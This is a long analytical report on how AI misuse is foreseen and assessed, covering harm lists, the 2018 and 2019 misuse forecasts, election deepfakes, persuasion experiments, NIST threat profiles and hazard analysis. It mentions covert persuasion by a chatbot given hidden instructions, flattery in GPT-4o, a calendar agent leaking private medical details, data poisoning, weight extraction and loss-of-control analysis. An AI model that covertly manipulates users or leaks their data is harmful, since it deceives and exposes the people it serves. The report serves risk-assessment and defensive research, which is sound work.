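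A list of harms is less useful for designing tests and filters, because these have to deal with particular tasks. Anyone who thought about chatbots and crime surely listed fraud, but that entry would not have led a tester to try letters to bereaved families. The list can also have gaps, especially for harms that build up slowly or that nobody intends. OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not measure flattery, and a list of weapons and cyberattacks would not have prompted anyone to add it. Listing harms is therefore a fairly good answer to the argument that uses cannot be listed in advance when the concern is a few catastrophes whose final steps are hard, but it works rather poorly for the many smaller harms that people can cause with a letter or a conversation.

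### Old crimes at new prices

Another possible objection is that criminals are not very original. OpenAI's reports mostly describe familiar frauds, and the attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026 exploited no new weaknesses. Existing knowledge of crime would probably be enough to write a good list of the crimes that people will commit with next year's models.

A textbook on crime would be a sensible place to start a list of misuses, and it might cover most of the losses for the next year or two. But it would describe crimes that were worth committing before AI lowered their cost. Suppose that researching a family and writing it a convincing letter takes $20 worth of a fraudster's time and brings in $5 on average, so he doesn't bother. If a model reduces the cost to ten cents, he makes $4.90 on every letter and has a reason to send thousands. This would still be fraud, but banks would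 have seen little of it before, and they might have designed their defences on the assumption that only rich customers receive carefully researched letters.

Records of misuse may make it look more familiar than it is, because investigators find what they know how to look for and sort it into categories they already have. For example, activists used AI to recreate the voices of people who had died in school shootings, which did not fit any usual category of crime.

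### Good coverage without completeness

A complete list may be unnecessary. Edison's list of uses for the phonograph had gaps, but a company that planned its business around dictation and music would have done well. A safety team might likewise accept a list that covered 95% of the risk.

The difficulty is in knowing what share a list covers, because the total includes the risks that are not on it. A list can also cover nearly all incidents and still miss most of the harm. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 incidents are listed frauds costing $5,000 each, and the remaining one is an unlisted attack costing $20 million:

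harm from listed incidents: 999 × $5,000 = $4,995,000

harm from the unlisted incident: $20,000,000

share of harm covered by the list: 4,995,000 ÷ 24,995,000 = 20%

A developer could try to avoid the problem by listing only the conditions in which its system is safe. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) observes that general-purpose systems have no specification to check them against, and proposes predicting where a system will work instead of verifying it everywhere. It gives the example of self-driving systems that perform equally well on average. One has trouble on winding roads and another in fog, but both are easier to use safely than a system whose failures follow no pattern, because their owners can avoid those conditions. This approach is promising for mistakes but less so for misuse, because a user's intent to commit fraud is harder to observe than fog. AI Dungeon's players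 also showed how easily people can go beyond the uses a deployer had in mind.

Statisticians can estimate how much a list is missing with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose investigators have recorded 1,000 incidents, and 30 kinds of misuse appear in the record exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a kind they have never seen is then roughly 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The estimate does not account for severity. It also assumes that the next incident comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones, which a new model or a determined adversary could quickly change. And it requires a record of real incidents, which does not exist for an unreleased model.

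## What earlier predictions of AI misuse got right and wrong

Some predictions about the misuse of earlier AI are now old enough to compare with events. A prediction can be right or wrong about the kind of misuse, its form, how common it becomes and when it happens. Suppose someone had predicted in 2018 that by 2020 criminals would flood the public with AI-written emails from fake banks. The prediction would match the bereavement fraud in the kind of misuse and partly in its form, since the fraudster posed as a bank but used the post. It would be wrong about scale and timing, since the fraudster sent only forty letters, years after 2020.

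### Nineteen scenarios from 2018

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, described attacks that seemed plausible within five years. The report grew out of an Oxford workshop of specialists in AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. They considered only deliberate attacks, and offered their scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts. Eight concerned digital security:

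| Scenario | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Personalised phishing, and later chatbots and faces that imitate real people | Happened, including a fake video call that cost one company $25 million |
| Automatic discovery of software flaws | Happened. In 2024 Google used an AI agent to find an unknown flaw in the database program SQLite |
| Hacking that chooses targets, avoids detection and reacts to defenders | Partly. Agents carry out much of an attack alone, but many are still noisy |
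| Crowds of human-like bots that overwhelm a website | No well-known attack. Programs collecting training data have overloaded some sites, but unintentionally |
| Automated payments and talks with victims | Happened, as with the AI receptionist in the Cambodian dating scam |
| Choosing victims by wealth and willingness to pay | Partly. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacker had used Claude to set ransoms from victims' financial records |
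| Poisoning the data that AI learns from | Mostly experiments and protests, such as artists altering their own pictures |
| Copying a model by sending it many questions | Partly. In 2024 researchers recovered a small part of some OpenAI models' weights this way |

Brundage and colleagues rightly suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language, and scammers now rely on chatbots for translation. But in one of their stories, AI works out that a woman would click on an advertisement for model trains, and a human freelancer then writes the malware. Most of the hackers in Anthropic's study of banned accounts instead used Claude to develop malware or other tools.

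The five scenarios for physical security have fared worse as predictions about criminals and terrorists:

| Scenario | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Terrorists turning commercial drones or vehicles into weapons | Terrorists use drones, but people usually steer them |
| Technology such as self-aiming rifles giving unskilled people expert abilities | No well-known attack with such a rifle |
| One person attacking with many armed drones | No well-known case outside war |
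| Coordinated swarms | In war. Israel reportedly used one in Gaza in 2021 |
| Attacks by machines out of contact with the attacker | In war. Some drones in Ukraine steer themselves after jamming cuts their radio link |

The fear in the second scenario has become much more important, but in another form. Developers now worry that a chatbot could teach a novice to make a biological weapon, a danger none of the 19 scenarios mentions. Brundage and colleagues expected machines that would aim weapons on an attacker's behalf, whereas a chatbot gives advice. Police said that a man who blew up a truck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives.

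The remaining six scenarios concerned political security:

| Scenario | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| States using automated surveillance to suppress dissent | Happened. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to trace a peaceful protester |
| Realistic fake videos of leaders | Happened. In March 2022 a fake President Zelensky told Ukrainian soldiers to surrender |
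| Personalised disinformation for voters in swing districts | Feasible, but personalising the message seems to add little |
| Finding influential people to bribe or mislead | Partly. Documents that Vanderbilt University researchers examined in 2025 describe a Chinese company's profiles of American public figures |
| Flooding channels with noise to hide information | Junk is plentiful, but people mostly produce it for money |
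| Steering people through what platforms show them | Difficult to establish from outside |

The evidence on personalisation comes from an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK, described in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). Models that put more facts into their answers changed more minds, while tailoring the answers to people's attitudes and backgrounds made little difference. The list of scenarios includes fake videos of politicians but not fake sexual images of private people, which have since become a widespread form of abuse.

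The timing of these predictions is harder to judge because the five-year forecast period ended in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the misuse that fits the scenarios came later. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at a hackers' conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI sooner, within twelve months. In early 2018, Brundage and colleagues still knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they noted that one would be difficult to recognise.

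### GPT-2 and the model that OpenAI held back

A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word on eight million web pages. Because of fears like these, it released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses that OpenAI could foresee: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, producing abusive or fake social media posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. It also allows for uses that OpenAI could not anticipate.

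The full GPT-2 model wrote a good passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November. By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the model's text seemed. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely higher than the version half its size, which scored 6.72. Another group had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

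In November 2019, OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no sign that anyone was doing it. This doesn't settle whether the February warning was a false alarm, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of those nine months. After November, anyone could run the full model privately. OpenAI said it could not be aware of every threat.

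All four fears came true with later models. For example, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fake news stories. They aimed the stories at small and medium-sized outlets, and some legitimate outlets published them. The 2019 list was accurate about the kinds of misuse and fairly accurate about their form, but it was early. OpenAI said that November that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, which was a better forecast than the original warning about GPT-2.

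### What OpenAI found when people used GPT-3

OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3 through an API in June 2020. It started with a small group, reviewed what customers planned to build, and limited how much text they could generate. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which covers the first two years, reports that misuse often took different forms from those OpenAI had feared most.

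OpenAI designed its rules and detection mainly for the risks that research had suggested, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model. Over two years, it stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some advertised dubious medical products, and others acted out racist fantasies with the model. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be rarer.

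The 2019 list included spam, so the medical advertisements were a known misuse that turned out to be more common than expected. The list also included abusive social media posts, but someone who plays out a racist fantasy with a chatbot may never post any of it, so this seems closer to a misuse that OpenAI had not thought of.

OpenAI also foresaw that people might use GPT-3 to write propaganda, but it designed one safeguard for the wrong form of this misuse. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think short posts might be more dangerous, because they can make misleading material seem popular and spread it further. For example, a propagandist with one convincing article may gain more from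 500 approving comments than from 500 more articles.

OpenAI had not expected some of the misuse it saw, so it had no clear policy on it and took longer to deal with it. Existing tests often did not resemble this misuse, so OpenAI built its own tools to detect content such as hate speech, harassment and the encouragement of self-harm. It had also first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it filtered less toxic material from the training data than it might otherwise have.

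OpenAI's account doesn't include figures for each kind of misuse, so nobody can calculate how wrong its expectations were. OpenAI's controls may also have kept propagandists away. A government running a covert campaign had good reason to avoid a service that reviewed its customers and monitored their requests, while a seller of dubious pills might still have tried it. The account is strong evidence that OpenAI overlooked some common misuses, but weaker evidence that few people wanted to use GPT-3 for propaganda.

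### Two elections and a missing flood

Political disinformation remained the most prominent fear. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) reports that the 2024 US presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election". Experts had warned that deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or sound) and fabricated evidence of fraud could reach voters in large numbers.

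Some people did use AI to deceive voters in 2024. In January, phone calls imitating Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. But in December Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a study of 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. They found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported the same month that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around several major elections. Neither count includes fakes that nobody recognised, but a very large number of fakes would have been hard to miss.

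American campaigns used AI much more in 2026 than in 2024. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle. That would put 2024 spending at about $62,000 at most, so little that researchers may have missed many of that year's AI ads. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for 90% of the 2026 ads, so most of the money came from ordinary American campaigners rather than foreign agents.

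AI-generated political ads seem to have achieved little. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, although Republicans had bought most of the AI ads. These results are stronger evidence against a huge effect than against a small one, because larger events could easily have hidden the effect of ads that won over one voter in a hundred.

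### Persuasive in a conversation

These disappointing results came at a time when AI was extremely persuasive in experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared it with some of the best human persuaders they could find. In their main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers paid champion debaters to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated:

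| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's main advantage was apparently how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very bad at noticing which claims were false.

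In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Few of these effects lasted. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people had a second chance to donate about four and a half months later, there was no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

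Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. The researchers recruited American voters to use a specially built chatbot for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy at the end.

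Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

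The chatbot rarely had a chance to make its covert argument. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had come across the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. By the end, 40% of the group still had not come across it. Rarity explains only part of the weak result, because the estimated effect was just 0.068 even among people who did receive a covert argument. These arguments were brief, and users rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it.

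The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that such effects fade. But even among people whose chatbot had an opening in the last day, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one. Opinions on basic income should be fairly easy to change, so a covert campaign might have less effect on opinions about abortion or immigration. The effect might be larger if a company were less subtle or trained its model specifically to persuade.

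The difficulty of getting people to listen can outweigh a large advantage in argument. Tadepalli cites a campaign that used chatbots to text voters, of whom only 1.7% replied. Suppose such a campaign texts a million people, and everyone who replies is as easy to move as the people in the open conversation:

1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.21 = 3,570 votes

That is about 0.36% of the people it texted, which is optimistic because many would soon stop replying. It could still decide a very close election. Simon cites an estimate that winning a voter with AI costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. Persuasion has become cheaper, but by much less than the price of generating text would suggest.

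### Why warnings are hard to score

A prediction of misuse can turn out wrong because people acted on it. Within weeks of the fake Biden calls, American regulators declared AI-generated voices in automated calls illegal without the recipient's consent. If fewer such calls followed, the warnings might be part of the reason. Safeguards in models can also limit misuse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed AI models to argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could raise or lower belief, but an instruction to use only accurate information greatly weakened the arguments for conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to make them.

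This explanation can also be used to excuse any mistaken forecast, so it needs independent evidence. One test is to remove a precaution and see whether misuse increases. OpenAI came close to this with its pilot study of longer texts. The length limits turned out to matter little, so they are a poor explanation for why OpenAI's fears about long political articles did not come true on GPT-3, although its other controls may still have helped.

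Vague predictions have the opposite problem, because they are almost bound to come true. Brundage and colleagues wrote that people would undoubtedly invent malicious uses they had not foreseen. They were right, but the prediction would have been hard to disprove. They also gave no probabilities for their scenarios. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance of happening by a certain date, others can score the forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome. The penalty is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A scenario described only as plausible can't be scored this way, and someone also has to decide how closely an event must match it. The Las Vegas bombing fits the broad idea of attackers repurposing commercial AI, but it hardly resembles an attack in which a self-driving vehicle delivers explosives.

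When misuse goes undetected, a correct prediction of it looks like a false alarm. Until someone discovered the seven invented reporters, any count of fake news operations would have omitted theirs. A count of AI-written spam would also omit anyone who ran GPT-2 at home to write it in 2020 and was never caught. These omissions bias the record towards the conclusion that people worried too much, and the bias is largest for open-weight models and for misuse that victims don't notice.

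### Kinds are easier to foresee than numbers

With these reservations, the record suggests that the kinds of misuse are easier to predict than their form or frequency. Together, the 2018 and 2019 lists named fraud, hacking, impersonation, propaganda and surveillance, which cover most of the misuse that companies now report. But most of these categories are familiar kinds of crime, and they are so broad that a prediction of "fraud" would have been correct in almost any decade.

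The form misuse takes depends on what the technology turns out to do well. In 2018, robots and drones seemed a natural way for AI to help an unskilled attacker, and few people expected the most widely used AI product to be a chatbot. How often misuse happens also depends on factors such as how much it pays, how easily people can reach their victims, and who is watching. OpenAI knew more about GPT-3 than anyone else but was still surprised by what people misused it for most. It was better prepared to detect political propaganda than advertisements for dubious medicines.

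This is a small record for judging forecasters in general. Miles Brundage led the 2018 report, worked on OpenAI's 2019 announcement and was the first author of its 2022 account, so the three share some assumptions. Career investigators of consumer fraud might have ranked the pills higher.

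## Finding risks by reasoning: lists, threat profiles, scenarios and hazard analysis

Developers can look for ways a model might be misused before it is finished and without a record of incidents. They can ask fraud investigators, go through published lists of risks, write out how a particular crime would proceed, or borrow the hazard analysis methods that engineers use for chemical plants and aircraft. The results depend heavily on who does the analysis and how precisely they can say what the system is for.

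### What lists of risks cover

A published list is the easiest place to start. A safety team goes through the entries and asks whether each harm could happen with its model. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the AI Risk Repository as a checklist. They sorted most of its 1,725 entries, drawn from 74 documents, into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 narrower subdomains.

The documents address an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. More than three quarters discuss the failures and limitations of AI systems, but only 7% discuss risks from several AI agents interacting, as in the teams of agents whose software missed patients with sepsis. Five documents chosen at random would have about a 70% chance of all leaving out those risks.

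The Repository itself covers all 24 subdomains only because Slattery and colleagues adjusted their categories to fit the risks they had collected. If all 74 documents missed a risk, there would be no empty subdomain to show the gap. They also left out documents in languages other than English and documents about a single sector or type of risk, so they suggest that someone working on medical diagnosis, for example, might do better with a specialised list.

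Lists are also rather general, so an entry for fraud would not lead most teams to the bereavement letter. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, similarly objected that earlier catalogues of harms don't explain how a harm would arise in a particular system, how likely it is, or how to look for it.

### Threat profiles, step by step

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends a more specific procedure in its 2025 draft guidelines. In Practice 1.1, a developer forecasts a planned model's capabilities by studying similar models already in use, called proxy models. The developer should prioritize widely used models, but weaker ones are also informative, because if a weaker model already poses a risk, the new one probably needs a test for it. The developer also estimates how far off the forecast could be, and may let experts experiment with partly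 trained versions of the new model to look for misuses nobody has thought of.

In Practice 1.2, the developer turns these forecasts into threat profiles before training begins. Like the bereavement fraud profile, each one covers the actor, the tasks, how the model helps and the harm. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a government, for example, would use an automatic search for software flaws differently. In Practice 1.3, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat, compared with what people can already do using existing tools.

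Suppose that a developer plans a model that can hold a conversation in a copy of anyone's voice. Looking at existing voice models, it would soon find misuse such as the calls that imitated Joe Biden in New Hampshire. It might then write a profile for a small gang that telephones older people and pretends to be a relative in trouble. The harm is lost savings and a good deal of distress:

| Task | Importance of the model | Existing barriers |
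|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to call | Low | The gang doesn't know who has savings |
| Sound like the relative | High | Some voice services check whose voice a customer is copying |
| Keep the conversation going | High | The victim may ask something only the relative would know |
| Obtain the money | Low | Banks question unusual payments |

For Practice 1.3, the developer might estimate the extra losses that its model would cause in a year. These invented figures show how quickly the uncertainty grows:

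low estimate: 10,000 extra calls × 0.1% that succeed × $2,000 = $20,000

high estimate: 100,000 extra calls × 1% that succeed × $10,000 = $10,000,000

The low and high figures for each quantity differ by a factor of five or ten, but the totals differ by a factor of 500. A developer can't tell from these figures whether to spend $1 million to prevent this fraud. The profile is still useful because it identifies the two tasks in which the model matters most. It also suggests that banks would protect victims by questioning unusual payments, whatever voice tool the gang used.

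A threat profile begins with someone who wants to do harm, and the institute's guidelines explicitly exclude accidents. No profile would cover a widow who used the same model to copy her late husband's voice, talked to it every evening and stopped seeing her friends. Profiles can also miss people who are neither criminals nor hostile governments, such as the activists who recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings. The institute wants developers to record why they judged their profiles' coverage to be adequate, but the only method Practice 1.2 gives for judging this is to consult real data, case studies and experts.

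### What critics of the draft wanted

NIST says more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, proposed that developers of less capable models write fewer and simpler profiles. They also objected that the draft did not specify who should make risk estimates or how to combine estimates from several people. Practice 1.3 in the second draft still leaves both questions open, so in the voice fraud example, a developer could reach almost any conclusion by choosing whose estimates to use.

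The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, was more pessimistic. It argued that such estimates might be too uncertain to guide decisions, and that developers should treat the uncertainty as a reason for caution. It also wanted developers to record their predictions about models' abilities and how accurate these turned out to be. Without such a record, a developer could be wrong by a factor of 500 every year without finding out. The second draft includes something similar, a comparison of past risk assessments with what proxy models actually did.

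Other critics were more concerned with who writes the profiles. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) recommended consulting independent experts, because a developer's employees have an interest in the outcome. It also recommended consulting social scientists, who may know more than engineers about how offenders behave. For example, someone who has interviewed victims of voice-cloning scams is more likely than an engineer to know why they paid.

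Profiles suit some risks better than others. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) proposed separating predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) added that AI agents will weaken the connection between what a deployer intended and what happens. If several companies' agents cause a harm together, it may be hard to say whom the profile should name.

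The second consultation closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the comments as being processed.

### Scenarios, panels and the people affected

In scenario writing, people write short stories about how something might go wrong, and researchers then pick out the actors, causes and harms. The method suits people who have useful experience but would not know how to fill in a threat profile. In a study published in 2024, Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger had 119 people write about how generative AI might harm the news. The writers included news consumers, content creators and technology developers, and the groups expected different harms.

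A detailed story can make a risk seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though two events can't be more likely together than either is alone. Scenarios are therefore better for finding risks than for judging how likely they are.

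Expert panels usually work from a draft instead of a story. For their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues had outside specialists review early chapters, then sent a combined draft to their international advisers, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. With this many reviewers, someone is likely to notice a missing risk within the panel's remit. But the 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of what AI can do, so it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope deliberately, to complement other work, but a developer who used the table of contents as a checklist would still miss those four subjects.

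Participatory methods involve people who build, use or live with a system. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) studied image generators that artists use to make storyboards, the rough drawings film-makers use to plan scenes. They interviewed eight people and held a workshop with fifteen, drawn from the tools' developers and the artists. From this and other research, Rismani listed six possible losses that an analysis limited to injury and property damage would miss: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation.

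The analysis also identified the spread of false or harmful content as a hazard, but connected it to losses of quality and reputation. A woman whose face someone had put into a fake sexual image would probably describe her loss very differently, but the participants were people who make or use the tools, so nobody in her position took part. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the six losses the researchers would have thought of on their own.

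### Asking a language model

Language models can suggest possible harms with little effort. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had ChatGPT propose causes of hazards for three increasingly complex versions of a simple system, and concluded that language models might be useful to human analysts. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2023) tested AHA!, a tool that presents a use of AI, something the AI might do wrong and a group this might affect, and prompts respondents to suggest harms that could follow. Crowd workers and a language model suggested 4,113 harms for five uses of AI. Their combined suggestions were more varied than those from either alone, which is a good reason to use both.

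Newer tools automate more of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to perform a full hazard analysis, which many organisations have not attempted because of the cost. The paper also applies hazard analysis to the tool itself. One hazard it identifies is that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system. A careless manager might also skew the analysis by accident, by describing only a chatbot's intended uses.

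### Hazard analysis needs a purpose

Engineers have more systematic ways to imagine what could go wrong. One of the best known is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which dates from the 1970s and is widely used in industries such as chemicals, according to *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016). A team divides a process into parts and writes down what each part should do. It then applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", to imagine how each part could deviate from its intended function.

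Suppose a pharmacy chain wants its chat assistant to check a customer's prescriptions before recommending a painkiller. Four guide words produce four possible failures:

| Guide word | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| No | The assistant recommends a painkiller without checking |
| Part of | It reads only the most recent prescription |
| Other than | It reads another customer's prescriptions |
| Late | It checks after the customer has paid and left |

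Any of these could lead to a man on warfarin going home with ibuprofen, and the team found them without knowing anything about the model inside the assistant. But the table starts from a clear statement of what the assistant should do, and such a statement is much harder to write for a chatbot meant to help with whatever people ask.

HAZOP also assumes that problems arise only when a system departs from its intended design, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains. The bereavement fraud involved no such departure, because the chatbot was asked for a courteous letter and wrote one.

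Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, is better suited to harm that occurs while every part works as designed. Analysts begin with the losses they want to avoid and decide which parts of the system they can control. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information each controller gets back. Next they ask how each of the controller's actions could be unsafe, for example because the controller takes it too late, stops it too soon or never takes it. Finally they work out what could cause each unsafe action, such as a doctor misunderstanding an alarm.

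*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA for an agent that resolves conflicts in people's calendars. The agent has three tools, which list events, change events and send emails. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, revealing the reason. There is no attacker and each tool works as it should, but using the tools together causes harm.

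Doshi and colleagues started with what people value, including the user's privacy and coworkers' wish to hear promptly about changes. From this they derived requirements, then precise rules that software outside the agent could enforce, such as blocking private details from emails. They tested the rules in a simplified mathematical model of the system. A checking program quickly found ways to leak private information when the rules were absent, but found none in the limited sequences of actions it examined once they were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

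They chose a calendar agent because general-purpose agents do so many things that precise safety requirements are hard to write. Khlaaf makes a similar argument about general-purpose models. Engineers assess a system's safety for particular operating conditions. A self-driving car that is safe on motorways in clear weather, for example, may be dangerous in a city or in snow. Developers of general-purpose models had not defined such conditions, so the number of possible applications made assessing the risks "intractable". Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a "generic" vehicle for every kind of use.

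Stating the conditions would not solve everything because, as Khlaaf also points out, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers can often predict how ordinary software will behave from its design. They can infer much less from a model's design, even if the model has a narrow job.

### One deployment at a time

Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately. Rismani and colleagues did this with the image generator. "Use of the demo" was too vague for them to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they looked at someone making and publishing a storyboard. That person chooses the prompts and decides whether to publish the result, and the tool's filters can block some pictures.

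This approach is convincing for the pharmacy because the pharmacy knows what its assistant is for. It also divides the work among companies. If 5,000 companies built products on one model and each assessment took 80 hours, the total would be 400,000 hours. That is probably too much for the developer's safety team, but each company would need only two weeks of one person's time.

It helps least with widely used products such as ChatGPT, which is a particular deployment but has a purpose almost as broad as the model's. Narrower products may also be used for other purposes. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, got it to discuss any topic. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that AI systems can operate outside their prescribed contexts, which makes past patterns of risk a poor guide. The pharmacy would therefore have to make its assistant refuse other subjects and check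 that it does.

Assessments also go out of date. Rismani and colleagues found that updates, retraining or wider use could outpace existing safeguards in all three systems they studied. Traditional STPA usually deals with machines whose abilities stay fixed. A pharmacy whose supplier replaces the model every few months would have to keep revisiting its analysis.

Analysts can also study the developer's own organisation, which has known staff and procedures even if its model has no single purpose. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a typical developer that uses AI agents to write its own code. They looked in companies' published documents and the law, and found someone with authority to widen a model's deployment but nobody with authority to narrow it. They rejected HAZOP because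 it assumes a clear design and no adversary. This kind of analysis can find weaknesses in how a company would handle a harmful use, but it won't provide a list of harmful uses.

### Estimating what two teams have missed

Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to find different hazards in the same material, because each analyst has to decide what counts as a loss and where the system ends. A developer can use these differences to estimate how many hazards none of the analysts found. Unlike Good's method for estimating unseen kinds of misuse, this doesn't require a record of incidents, so the developer can do it before release.

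Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that two teams study the same chatbot without talking to each other. One lists 40 hazards and the other lists 30, and 12 hazards are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40 hazards, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all the hazards there are, then its list of 30 implies a total of 100:

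hazards on at least one list: 40 + 30 − 12 = 58

estimated total: 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

estimated hazards on neither list: 100 − 58 = 42

A manager who had been pleased with 58 hazards might feel differently after learning that 42 more were probably missing. But the estimate assumes that a hazard one team finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. People who think alike break this assumption, because the same hazards come easily to both teams and the same ones escape them. Suppose there are really 380 hazards, of which 80 are easy to think of:

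| Hazards | Actual number | Found by team one | Found by team two | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to think of | 80 | 36 | 27 | 12 |
| Hard to think of | 300 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 380 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

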